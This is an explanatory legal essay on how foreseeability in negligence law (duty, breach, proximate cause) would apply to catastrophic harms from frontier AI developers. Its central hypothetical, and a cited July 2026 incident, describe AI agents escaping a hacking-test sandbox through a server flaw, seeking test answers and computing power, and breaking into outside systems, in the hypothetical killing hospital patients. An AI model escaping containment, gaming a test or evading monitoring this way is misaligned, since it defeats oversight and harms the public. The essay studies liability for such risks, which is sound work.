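# Foreseeability in negligence law and novel catastrophic risks from frontier AI

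## Negligence and the catastrophes at issue

Negligence is a part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. A person who harms another through lack of reasonable care must pay for the damage if it was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the same position would have recognised the risk at the time. Foreseeability is usually easy to judge for car crashes and slippery floors because the risks are well known. It is harder to judge for unprecedented harms, which include several of the disasters that AI researchers warn about. If one of these disasters happened, the victims' chances of compensation would depend largely on what a court thought the company behind the AI system could have foreseen.

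The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and that judges rather than legislatures made most of it. The fifty states therefore have closely related but not identical versions of negligence law. English law has the same origins.

### The elements of the claim

The Arizona Supreme Court listed the elements of negligence in *Quiroz v. ALCOA* (2018) as a duty, a breach of that duty, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damages. Nearly every state counts four elements, according to Goldberg and Zipursky's *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law* (2001). "Causal connection" covers two inquiries, and separating them gives five elements. The plaintiff must prove all of them, ordinarily by showing that each is more likely than not.

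A motorist looks at a phone while driving and kills a pedestrian. The motorist owes a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward a class of people, here everyone else on the road. Looking at the phone is a breach, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. To determine breach, California jurors decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. The breach must also be a factual cause of the death, meaning that the death would not have happened without it. If the pedestrian stepped out so late that no driver could have stopped, the claim fails for lack of factual cause, however bad the driving was.

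Proximate cause limits which consequences of a breach the defendant must pay for. Suppose the crash also brings down a power line, and that evening a man three streets away burns his hand on a candle. He would not have lit the candle without the crash, but he will probably get no compensation. English lawyers call this limit remoteness. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, calls it "scope of liability". Steenson (2023) explains that the key question under the *Restatement* is whether the harm was of the same general type as the harm that made the conduct wrongful.

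The last element is injury. Death, bodily harm and damage to property all count, but courts are much less willing to hear a negligence claim for lost revenue alone.

The judge decides duty as a question of law, and the jury normally decides the other elements. Smith (2023) describes the rule on duty in a study of Iowa cases and adds that the details of duty vary by state. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a law school casebook, offers a reason for giving duty to judges. A ruling on duty covers a whole category of accidents, and a judge who has seen hundreds of cases can spot the categories, whereas most jurors will hear at most a few cases in a lifetime. One Texas judge, in an opinion on the Texas Courts website, called negligence and proximate cause "quintessential jury questions" and worried that judges were absorbing them into duty. A judge may take breach or causation away from the jury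 only when reasonable people could not disagree about the answer.

For a company facing a very large claim, it matters a great deal whether a judge or a jury decides an issue. A judge's ruling that no duty existed can end the case before trial, and if an appeal court makes that ruling, lower courts in the same state will apply it to later claimants with similar stories. A jury's verdict binds only the parties and usually comes as a single answer without reasons. In England a judge sitting alone decides every issue and has to give reasons, which is partly why English cases are so useful on fine points of foreseeability.

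### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm it caused even if it took all due care. One form covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. Judges consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) thought that building the most powerful AI systems could conceivably qualify, but noted that courts are slow to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities. Scholars disagree about whether courts should include AI.

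Products liability is the other main alternative. A person injured by a defective product can recover from the commercial seller without proving that the seller was careless. In practice, the doctrine is less strict for design defects, because deciding whether a design was defective often means weighing its risks against its benefits, much as a jury does in a negligence case.

It is unsettled whether an AI model is a "product". A federal trial court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that a chatbot was one, but a California trial court had earlier declined to treat social media platforms as products. A more basic limit for catastrophes, which Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, is that products liability applies only where somebody has sold or distributed the product. If thieves steal a model from a company's servers,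 or the model does damage while the company is still using it in-house, there has been no sale, but negligence still covers the harm. Ramakrishnan calls ordinary negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

Courts have little guidance so far. Most injury suits against developers of general-purpose AI have alleged that chatbots encouraged suicides or killings, with one or a few victims in each case. In October 2024 the American Law Institute began its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project, which aims to derive principles for AI cases from existing tort doctrine. Its participants include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

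### Developers, models and agents

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights through an automated process of trial and error rather than by hand, first training the model on much of the text on the internet and then rewarding good performance on tasks. The developer therefore has to test the model to find out what it will do, whereas the author of an ordinary program can tell from the code. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it carry out a plan of many steps with little supervision. Developers usually run their newest agents internally before releasing them, chiefly to speed up their own research.

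### Three routes to catastrophe

A malfunction, in the narrow sense, is a failure of reliability, in which the system makes an error while doing its intended task. For example, a model that helps run a power grid might misread a sensor and black out a region. Legally, this looks much like any other machine failure.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and users did not intend. Van der Merwe and his co-authors give the example of a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. They think this possibility was at least arguably foreseeable to the developer, even though nobody asked for the hacking or predicted it.

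Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. In one example, a criminal builds a destructive computer worm with a model that the company released without reasonably effective safeguards. The system did what its user wanted, and the plaintiff's claim against the company is difficult because the criminal's wrongdoing came between the model's release and the injury.

Other writers classify these risks differently, so their labels need some care. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers misuse, misalignment and mistakes, and adds structural risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups unreliability and loss of control as "malfunctions", according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and Ramakrishnan also uses "malfunction" for misaligned behaviour. The difference between errors and misalignment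 matters for foreseeability, because a company can know that its system makes errors without having any reason to think that it will work around the company's own controls. Structural or systemic risks, such as damage to elections or the labour market, mostly fall outside negligence, since there is seldom an injured person or damaged property to sue over.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The events covered include a cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight.

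A company can pay no more than it has, so once a loss exceeds its assets, the threat of damages stops growing with the harm. van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large losses because they think it unfair or socially undesirable. Tort law cannot address a catastrophe in which an AI system kills everyone or destroys the courts, because it imposes its sanction after the harm and needs a living claimant and a working court.

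### The test-escape case

A hypothetical shows how the rules apply to such a catastrophe. In March, a frontier AI developer tests how well agents running on its unreleased model can break into computers. The agents attack practice targets inside a sandbox, a closed network meant to have no route to the internet. The testers have switched off the model's usual refusals to hack so that the score will reflect its full ability.

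The developer had some warning. In January, during an earlier round of the same test, agents had passed messages to one another through an internal server meant only to supply the sandbox with software. A security engineer wrote to the head of research that an agent able to misuse the server like this might escape through it. The engineer recommended a live monitor, a separate program that would watch the sandbox's traffic and shut the test down if an agent did something outside its task. The monitor would have cost $2 million and delayed the work by two weeks. The head of research thought it was a good idea but postponed it until after the model's launch because a competitor was about to release a rival product. People at the company also knew of published experiments in which models had cheated on tests and bypassed restrictions. But no AI agent had ever killed anyone by escaping a test,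 and no one at the company had ever mentioned hospitals.

On the third night of the March test, the agent finds a flaw in the software server that nobody, including the manufacturer, knew about. It uses the flaw to reach the internet, where it looks for the answers to the test and for spare computing power. It breaks into a firm that maintains software for a group of nineteen hospitals, and from there it installs its own programs on the hospitals' machines, which stop working under the load. Patient records, laboratory results and medication systems are down for four days, and 61 patients die who would have lived with ordinary treatment. No person told the agent to leave the sandbox or to go near a hospital. Experts on both sides agree that the monitor would have stopped the agent within minutes. The families sue the developer, which has ample money to pay them.

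The sandbox, the disabled safeguards and the early warning have counterparts in a real incident from July 2026. By OpenAI's own account, its agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. The hospitals and the deaths have no counterpart in that incident.

This is a misalignment case because the company plainly did not intend the agent to break into hospital computers. The label is debatable, since the agent was trying to get a good score on the test the company had set it. Products liability is unlikely to help the families, because the developer had sold nothing. Injury is undisputed, and the experts' agreement about the monitor settles factual cause. That leaves duty, breach and proximate cause, and the developer's best argument on each is that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

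Whether that argument succeeds depends first on whose foresight counts. The standard is a reasonable person in the defendant's position, which here means a competent frontier AI developer. It does not matter that an ordinary member of the public may never have heard of a sandbox, or that the head of research may honestly have thought an escape impossible. The families must show what a competent developer would have recognised in March, before the test began, and cannot rely on what everyone learned from the disaster.

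The hardest part is describing the harm. The engineer had warned, roughly, that an agent might get out of the sandbox and damage other people's computers. No one had imagined that an agent would escape through an unknown flaw, search for test answers, stall the machines of nineteen hospitals and leave 61 patients dead. Both descriptions fit the same event, and the families will ask the court to adopt the first while the developer will ask for the second. The issue is therefore whether a reasonable frontier AI developer, in March and without hindsight, would have recognised a risk of this harm, and how much of what happened "this harm" has to include.

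## Where foreseeability is asked: duty, breach and proximate cause

Duty, breach and proximate cause each involve a different question about foreseeability. Lawyers use the same word for all three, and the confusion is notorious. Cardi (2005), in *Purging Foreseeability*, cites a torts professor who teaches that foreseeability might as well be called "strawberry shortcake". American lawyers still argue about where foreseeability belongs, using the terms set by *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928).

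### Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad

Helen Palsgraf had bought a ticket and was waiting on the platform when two men ran to catch another train as it moved off. The second jumped aboard with a package and looked about to fall, so a guard on the train reached out to help him in and a guard on the platform pushed him from behind. The package, which was about fifteen inches long and wrapped in newspaper, fell on the rails. It held fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, and they hit Palsgraf. A jury found for her and a first appeal court upheld the verdict, but the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled against her by four votes to three in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928).

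Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, reasoned that a person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant wronged her, not just that she was hurt by a wrong to somebody else. Carelessness wrongs only the people who a careful observer would have seen were in danger. In Cardozo's words, "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed". The guards may have been careless with the man's parcel, but nothing about it showed that dropping it could hurt someone at the far end of the platform. Even a guard who threw it down on purpose would not have appeared to threaten Palsgraf. The railroad had therefore not wronged her, and the majority never reached proximate cause. When she asked for a rehearing, the New York Court of Appeals said she would have lost even if she had stood nearer the explosion.

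Cardozo qualified the rule in two ways that matter for an AI accident. Someone who launches a force known to be destructive may still be liable even if it takes an unexpected path. Cardozo also left open whether someone is liable when carelessness that threatened only slight property damage injures a person.

Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to threaten other people's safety unreasonably. In his view, a driver who speeds down Broadway does wrong even if he misses every other car by an inch. Once an act is negligent, anyone it hurts may sue, and the only limit is proximate cause. Andrews wrote that the way courts draw this limit "is not logic. It is practical politics." For example, if a careless railroad's sparks set a haystack alight and the fire burned its owner's house and a neighbour's, New York law at the time let only the haystack's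 owner recover.

Andrews still considered foresight in deciding proximate cause, but he applied it from a later moment than Cardozo did. Nobody would expect a dropped parcel to injure a woman 25 or 30 feet away, but once there has been an explosion, an injury at that distance is easy to predict. Andrews could not rule as a matter of law that Palsgraf's injury was too remote, so he would have let her verdict stand.

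The decision became famous but did not settle the question. Prosser's *Palsgraf Revisited* (1953) records that the advisers on the first *Restatement of Torts* approved it by a narrow vote after a long debate, and that later courts remained divided and confused. Half a century later, Cardi found that courts in the same state reached different answers in different cases. Some judges considered whether the plaintiff was foreseeable twice, first under duty and then under proximate cause.

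### The three questions

For breach, foreseeability concerns the general risk of the defendant's conduct, whatever injury followed. The jury weighs how likely the conduct was to injure anyone, how bad the injuries could have been, and how burdensome it would have been to act differently. Cardi imagines two friends who get equally drunk and each pass out while driving home. One flattens a mailbox, while the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They will owe very different sums, but they were equally negligent because they ran the same risks. In the test-escape case, the jury would ask whether a competent developer would have foreseen that running the March test without a live monitor might seriously harm somebody. At this stage the families would not have to show that anyone could have predicted trouble at hospitals.

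For proximate cause, the jury asks whether the injury that occurred was among the dangers that made the conduct careless. A plaintiff who has proved breach can still lose on this element if the type of injury, the way it came about or the identity of the victim was unforeseeable. The type of injury usually has to be foreseeable only in general terms, so lawyers argue over how broadly to describe it.

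When deciding duty, a judge is supposed to ask what is foreseeable for classes of people. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that psychologists owe care to third parties whom their patients may attack, partly because psychologists as a class are well placed to foresee such attacks. The ruling covered the whole profession and did not depend on the details of Tatiana Tarasoff's death.

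Judges often look much more closely at the facts. In *Bryant v. Glastetter* (1995), police had arrested a drunk driver, and a passing motorist killed the tow-truck driver who came to remove the car. A California appeal court ruled that the drunk driver owed the tow-truck driver no duty, partly because people do not normally expect that kind of harm from drunk driving. Cardi objects that this is a proximate cause question, which belongs to the jury, and regards most discussion of foreseeability under duty as redundant in the same way. Goldberg and Zipursky defend a narrower role for foreseeability in duty. They argue that every duty is owed to someone, so a judge has to ask whether people in the defendant's position owe care to people in the plaintiff's position.

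### Foreseeability and duty in the states

*The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf* (Cardi, 2011) surveyed the duty decisions of every American jurisdiction. According to Cecil Abungu, a doctoral candidate at Cambridge who works on AI and tort law, the survey found that very few courts decide duty without foreseeability, and many treat it as the most important factor. Courts split about evenly over what has to be foreseeable. Some look to the harm, some to harm to this plaintiff, some to the risk, and some don't specify. Most judges examine the particular plaintiff's injury. Others ask whether the injury fits a class of risk, which tends to bring the particular facts back in. Only a handful of states ask just whether the conduct created some range of risk, and leave the plaintiff's own injury for proximate cause. Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) finds that little has changed since the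 survey, and Steenson also reports that most courts still use foreseeability to decide duty.

The American Law Institute took the opposite position in the *Restatement (Third)*. Under section 7, a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. A judge may make an exception only for a whole class of cases and for a stated reason of principle or policy. In comment j, an official note to the section, the Institute asks courts to leave foreseeability out of the duty decision. It reasons that foreseeability depends on the facts of each case, which the jury decides, whereas the judge decides policy.

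Steenson lists Arizona, New Mexico, Iowa and Nebraska as states that have accepted this approach, and Wisconsin as consistent with it. Delaware, Indiana and Kansas have declined to follow it, although the Kansas court expressly left the foreseeability point "for another day". Kentucky is hard to classify. Abungu lists it among the states that dropped foreseeability from duty, based on a 2013 decision, but in 2017 the same court warned that citing the *Restatement* did not mean it had adopted it.

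Removing foreseeability from the duty question does not by itself help injured people, as several asbestos cases show. Workers had carried asbestos fibres home on their clothes, and family members later fell ill. Courts in Tennessee and Virginia relied heavily on foreseeability and found that the employer owed the family member a duty. Arizona's courts had excluded foreseeability from duty, and in *Quiroz v. ALCOA* (2018) the Arizona Supreme Court held that the employer owed no duty to a worker's son, because no recognised relationship or public policy created one. Arizona had accepted the Institute's point about foreseeability but not its presumption that whoever creates a risk owes a duty. In the Virginia case, the chief justice argued in dissent for taking foreseeability out of duty so that judges would have more control over new kinds of liability.

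### What a ruling on duty can cut off

At the start of a case, before anyone has produced documents or testified, a judge can assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and still rule that no duty existed. The timing matters for accidents inside a company. The best evidence that the test-escape developer could have foreseen an escape is the security engineer's message to the head of research, which is in the developer's files. The families would normally get it through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. If the judge dismissed the case first, they might never learn that the message existed.

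A judge who takes evidence on duty can end up holding a trial without a jury. In a Texas case that Steenson describes, a robber attacked a visitor to an apartment complex. The trial judge heard opposing experts for two days and then ruled that the complex owed the visitor no duty. The Texas Supreme Court reinstated that ruling in 2017 because the visitor had offered no evidence on the burden of preventing such crimes. That burden is ordinarily one of the things a jury weighs when it decides breach.

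Judges also have more freedom on duty because they need not defer to what reasonable jurors might think. A plaintiff can therefore lose on duty even when the evidence would have gone to a jury on breach because reasonable jurors could disagree about it. Cardi nevertheless expected that moving foreseeability out of duty would change outcomes only at the margins, since judges could still dismiss the weakest cases when no reasonable jury would find for the plaintiff.

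Some evidence suggests that whether a judge or a jury decides foreseeability has effects outside the courtroom. *An Empirical Assessment of the Foreseeability Test* (Edwards, 2024) used differences in state precedent to compare accidental deaths, infant mortality and the number of tort cases filed. Whether courts considered foreseeability under duty or under proximate cause made little difference, but accidental deaths and infant mortality rose in states where judges rather than juries decided it. One possible explanation is that companies and hospitals take less care when a judge can stop a claim early, although other changes in the same states might account for part of the increase.

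### Abungu's categorical duty for AI agents

Abungu argues that courts should relax the foreseeability requirement when a person injured by an autonomous agent sues its developer. Abungu expects developers to respond that the exact chain of events was too novel or obscure for anyone to foresee, and argues that they should not benefit from this defense because their own design choices made the agents unpredictable. The proposal also relies on the premises that tort law protects life and bodily safety more strongly than money and that liability can push companies toward more careful development.

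Abungu would have courts relax the foreseeability requirement for duty, in states where the plaintiff must make a detailed showing before a jury hears the case, but leave it unchanged for breach and proximate cause. Juries have handled difficult scientific evidence before, and they already consider risk in general terms when they decide breach. The developer also needs some stage at which it can show that a particular injury was unforeseeable.

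The remedy therefore depends on the state. Abungu would change nothing in Oregon, where judges in effect presume foreseeability when they decide duty. Iowa and Nebraska follow section 7, so judges there presume a duty but may deny it for policy reasons. Abungu would let them deny it only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a significant national security concern. In states such as New York, where on this account duty depends on the particular facts, Abungu would have courts recognise a standing category of foreseeable harm. It would cover any personal injury, to any plaintiff, that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent the defendant developed, but not purely financial losses. An agent counts as autonomous if it at least decides how and when to carry out the steps of a task after a person has set the objective.

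Abungu gives the example of an agent that schedules a hospital's operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, who dies as a result. In a state with a fact-specific duty, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win before trial. With the category in place, the patient's family would only have to show a personal injury of a covered kind. The developer could still make the same argument, but it would have to convince a jury.

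In 2008, the tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating objected to removing foreseeability from duty. According to Abungu, they argue that a duty to prevent injuries regardless of foreseeability requires more of people than consideration for the legitimate claims of others, and so offends basic principles of legality and moral responsibility. It would also do little to make anyone more careful, because people cannot take precautions against what they cannot anticipate. But Esper and Keating criticize fact-specific duty rulings too, which they think leave courts without general rules and take over the jury's work.

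Abungu replies that the states in question have moved foreseeability to breach and proximate cause rather than abolished it, so nobody is liable for a harm that was unforeseeable at every stage. On precautions, Abungu argues that easier access to court is valuable in itself, and that developers might respond with general measures such as more transparent models. The first answer is convincing, but the second works only where someone could have recognised a general danger. In the test-escape case, a live monitor would have stopped the agent whatever it attacked, and the developer could have installed one without thinking of hospitals. If no competent developer could have seen any danger in the test, Esper and Keating would be right that a duty could not have made this one more careful, and the families should lose on breach.

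Abungu's grouping of the states is a bigger weakness. Arizona fits none of the three groups, since its judges neither consider foreseeability nor presume a duty. New York's placement is also doubtful, because a footnote in the same article lists two New York lower-court rulings among those that left foreseeability out of duty. New York judges have also denied duties for reasons unrelated to foreseeability. Cardi describes a case in which a power company's gross negligence caused a widespread blackout. The state's highest court held that the company owed no duty to non-customers, because such extensive liability might ruin it and endanger the public's power supply. A frontier AI developer facing claims from thousands of strangers could make a similar argument. Abungu proposes a strict limit on policy exceptions only for states like Iowa and Nebraska, so a New York judge might accept that an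 AI disaster was foreseeable and still refuse to find a duty.

### The test-escape case under each approach

Suppose the developer asks for dismissal at the outset, saying that it owed nothing to the patients of hospitals it had never dealt with.

On Cardozo's approach, the families must show that the danger to patients was apparent. The developer would say that any apparent danger was to computers, that the hospitals owned the computers, and that a wrong to a hospital's property gives its patients no claim. The families would answer that the parcel in Palsgraf's case looked harmless, whereas the developer had switched off the model's refusals to measure how well it could break into computers. That makes the agent look like a force known to be destructive, and the fact that such a force took an unexpected path is no excuse. The families have the stronger argument if they can show that a careful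 developer would have realised that people's lives depend on some of the computers an escaped agent could reach.

Andrews would easily find a duty, because running the test without the monitor unreasonably threatened somebody. He would also let the jury judge foresight from the moment the agent reached the internet, just as he judged it from the moment of the explosion. An unsupervised agent with strong hacking skills is much more obviously a danger to hospitals than a test inside a sandbox. The developer's remaining argument would be that too many events came between the test and the deaths.

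In Oregon the case would almost certainly go to a jury. In Iowa or Nebraska the judge would presume a duty because the developer's own test created the risk, and the developer would need a policy reason covering a whole class of cases to avoid that duty. It would probably argue that liability for testing accidents would discourage companies from testing for dangerous abilities. A judge who agreed would have to give that reason instead of calling the deaths unforeseeable, but the argument would fail under Abungu's stricter standard. The families would have a much harder case in Arizona. They had no relationship with the developer, so after *Quiroz* they would have to find a statute or other public policy that protects people like the patients.

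Where courts decide duty on the particular facts, the result depends on which side's description of the harm the judge adopts. A judge who accepts the developer's detailed version will probably find no duty, while one who accepts the families' broader version will probably find one, especially with the engineer's warning in evidence.

Abungu's category would spare the families that uncertainty. It covers any agent the defendant developed, including an unreleased model, and it covers malfunction as well as misalignment. The judge would find a duty, and the developer would have to make its case to the jury. It would struggle on breach, because the jurors would hear that it had put off the monitor after a written warning. It would have a better chance on proximate cause, where it could argue that the monitor was meant to prevent damage to computers and that the deaths of hospital patients are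 a different type of harm.

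## How exactly the harm must be foreseen: type, manner and extent

The developer's argument that the patients' deaths are a different type of harm relies on the rule that a defendant is liable only for types of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The manner and extent of the harm need not be foreseeable. Judges in London set out the rule in three appeals between 1961 and 1963, all about unexpected fires or burns. American courts mostly follow it, although a plaintiff can still lose if the chain of events was bizarre enough.

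### Oil, paraffin and molten cyanide

In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf, where molten metal from welding set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. After hearing evidence from a distinguished scientist, the trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The oil also congealed on the dock company's slipways, but the damage was slight and the company claimed nothing for it.

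Under the English rule of the time, the dock company could still win. In *Re Polemis* (1921), dockers had let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that lit petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. The charterers had to pay for the whole ship because the fire was the "direct" result of the carelessness, although nobody could have anticipated the spark. The Privy Council rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)*. It held that the damage must be of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen, and dismissed the negligence claim for the fire.

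The judges thought it unjust to make someone pay for every consequence of a trivial lapse, however grave and unforeseeable. They also found the old rule in *Polemis* illogical. Suppose an unforeseeable fire burns two neighbours' wharves, and the oil also foreseeably dirties one neighbour's slipway. Under *Polemis*, only the neighbour with the dirty slipway could recover for the fire. The judges also warned against hindsight: "After the event even a fool is wise." They treated "more extensive damage of the same kind" as a separate matter and did not change the rule on extent.

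The leading authority on manner is the House of Lords' decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish appeal. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a tent surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. Two boys aged eight and ten went in, and the younger knocked a lamp into the hole. Its paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy fell in and was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected the explosion. The Scottish courts rejected the claim for that reason, but all five judges in the House of Lords found for the boy.

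Lord Guest reasoned that an explosion is only one way a paraffin lamp can burn a child, and called it an immaterial event in the chain of causation. Lord Jenkins pointed out that the Scottish courts' approach would compensate a boy who set his clothes alight with the lamp but not one whose lamp blew up in his face. Lord Reid said that a defendant is liable even when the damage is "a good deal greater in extent than was foreseeable". He would have excused the Post Office only if some new and unexpected factor had caused the accident, but the cause was the lamp, a known source of danger that had "behaved in an unpredictable way".

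Nine months later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), the Court of Appeal went the other way on a similar-looking accident. A factory kept molten sodium cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius in a vat with a loose cover of asbestos cement. Somebody knocked the cover in. No one thought this dangerous, and two men moved closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people, including a worker who had come in with a message for the foreman. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over twenty years. Only experiments after the accident revealed that the material gives off water at such temperatures, which turns to steam and throws the liquid out.

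The judges rejected the argument by the worker's lawyer that a splash of hot liquid was foreseeable and that the eruption was only a magnified splash causing the same injury, a burn. A splash would have travelled about a foot, and there was no evidence that one had touched him. Lord Pearce, who had also sat in *Hughes*, thought it unrealistic to call a chemical eruption a variant of a splash. Unlike the lamp, the cover was not a known source of danger. It would not have been careless for the factory to drop the cover in on purpose, so dropping it by accident could not be careless either.

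In the test-escape case, the developer would compare the unknown flaw in the software server to the hidden chemistry of the cover, and the families would compare the agent to the lamp. The families have the better comparison. The developer knew the agent was dangerous and had a written warning about that very server, so the unknown flaw was only the way a known danger got out. The worker in *Doughty* was hurt only because of something nobody knew, whereas the engineer had warned of an escape before anyone found the flaw.

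### The thin skull

The best-known rule on extent concerns unusually fragile victims. If a careless cyclist knocks into a pedestrian hard enough to bruise most people, and the pedestrian dies because of an abnormally thin skull, the cyclist is liable for the death. The weakness must already exist when the defendant acts, as the legal philosopher Michael Moore explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. A defendant is not liable if a freakishly large natural event intervenes afterwards or the harm results from a freak coincidence. Section 31 of the *Restatement (Third)* also applies the rule when the victim's condition leads to a different type of harm, not just a more severe injury.

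Many of the 61 patients presumably died because they were already too ill to survive four days without laboratory results or proper medication. Under the thin-skull rule, the developer cannot defend itself by showing that healthier people would have lived. But the rule applies only once the defendant is liable for some harm to that person, so it does not help the families show that the developer was negligent toward hospital patients.

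### The risks that made the conduct negligent

Under section 29 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. In the *Restatement*'s example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so the hunter is not liable for it.

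In *Negligence in the Air*, Hurd and Moore (2002) trace the idea to *Gorris v Scott* (1874). A statute required ships to keep animals in separate pens. A shipowner ignored it, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The sheep might have survived in pens, but the plaintiff lost because the statute was meant to prevent the spread of disease.

Under section 29, the harm must be of a type that was likely and serious enough, given the reasons for taking the risk, to help make the conduct unreasonable. This is stricter than asking whether someone could have foreseen the harm, because a person with enough imagination can foresee almost anything. The Privy Council came close to the section 29 test in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, when it considered how likely a fire was, how bad it could be and how easily the crew could have prevented it.

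What the families argue on breach therefore affects what they can recover. Suppose they persuade the jury that a careful developer would have bought the $2 million monitor because an escaped agent might steal data and crash servers. The developer will answer that the risk of death was not among the reasons to buy it. The families would do better to prove at the breach stage that danger to people was one of the reasons a competent developer would have bought the monitor.

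Hurd and Moore think the test is incoherent, because whether a person is negligent depends on all the risks together. The monitor might be worth buying to guard against stolen data, ruined servers and a small chance of deaths together, even if none of these risks would justify the cost alone. No single risk would then make the failure to buy it negligent. They also object that the test lets quite blameworthy people avoid paying for harm they caused. A court could meet the first objection by counting every risk that a reasonable developer would have weighed, including the small chance of deaths. That reading would favour the families, but they would still need evidence that a reasonable developer would have thought of any danger to people.

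### A drifting ship and a flooded city

*Petition of Kinsman Transit Co.* (1964), from the federal appeals court in New York, shows that a negligence claim can succeed even when a strange chain of events led to the harm. *Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023) recounts the facts. One night in January 1959, ice and a strong current tore a 500-foot grain ship from its moorings on the Buffalo River. The ship's owner and the dock's owner had failed to secure it properly. It struck a second ship, whose keeper had left his post to watch television. Both ships drifted down to a drawbridge that was still closed because the operator had gone to a tavern. They knocked down its towers and jammed in the wreckage, and the river backed up behind them and flooded property for three miles upstream.

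Judge Henry Friendly allowed the owners of the flooded property to recover. They were foreseeable victims of a badly moored ship, and he did not require the damage to happen in a foreseeable way too. The flood came from the same physical forces that had made care necessary, and it was the same general sort of damage that a loose ship might be expected to do.

The developer would point to another passage in the opinion, where Friendly considered a patient who dies because a doctor cannot cross the broken bridge, and thought the patient's family would have no claim. The deaths in the test-escape case are somewhat like that, since the agent disabled something that medical staff depended on. The victims' families would reply that the bridge patient was outside the accident, while the agent ran its programs on the hospitals' own machines. Witt and Savige describe Friendly's approach as a rule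 against claims from people outside the "impact zone", but it is hard to say where that zone ends for an agent on the internet.

### The problem of description

All these rules require a court to describe the harm before deciding whether it was foreseeable, and the description can decide the case. *Hughes* and *Doughty* both involved burns from something hot, but each can also be described as a unique explosion. Zipursky (2009) refers to foreseeability's "accordion-like meaning". Clarence Morris, a torts scholar of the mid-twentieth century, thought that a few accidents are so ordinary or so freakish that everyone agrees on whether they were foreseeable. He observed that in the many cases between, courts call an accident foreseeable if they have described it in general terms and unforeseeable if they have described it in detail. Morris found "no authoritative guide to the proper way to describe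 facts".

Philosophers have made the objection more general. Hurd and Moore distinguish a particular harm, which happens once, from the type of harm that a defendant risked. A court has to decide whether the particular harm is an instance of the type. But every event is an instance of many types, some broad and some narrow, and nothing about the event itself determines which is the right one. Leon Green, Morris's colleague at Texas, concluded that courts decide cases using the facts and their common sense, and that foreseeability is a "word curtain" that hides the real reasons.

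Witt and Savige accept that the concept is indeterminate but think that lawyers, judges and juries have worked around this by developing conventions for recurring situations. Some conventions set the level of detail for describing what happened, as when Friendly asked about foreseeable victims and ignored the route the water took. Under others, a category of harm simply counts as foreseeable or unforeseeable. In reply to the philosophers, they add that the problem is more manageable in a lawsuit because the court chooses mainly between the two sides' descriptions, rather than among every possible one.

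In *Proximate Cause Decoded*, Grady (2002) is more optimistic. Grady divides proximate cause into two doctrines, one for accidents with multiple causes and one for accidents with multiple risks, and argues that sorting cases into the patterns within each doctrine reliably predicts their outcomes.

Both answers work best where there are many earlier cases. There are none about AI agents that escape from tests and kill people, so a judge would have to borrow a pattern from cases about fires, drifting ships or escaped animals. Choosing among these patterns amounts to choosing a description. Witt and Savige also warn that conventions depend on agreement about what the law is for, and they think that agreement is weakening. Abungu's standing category for injuries by autonomous agents would work like one of their conventions, but courts would have to adopt it before any consensus had formed.

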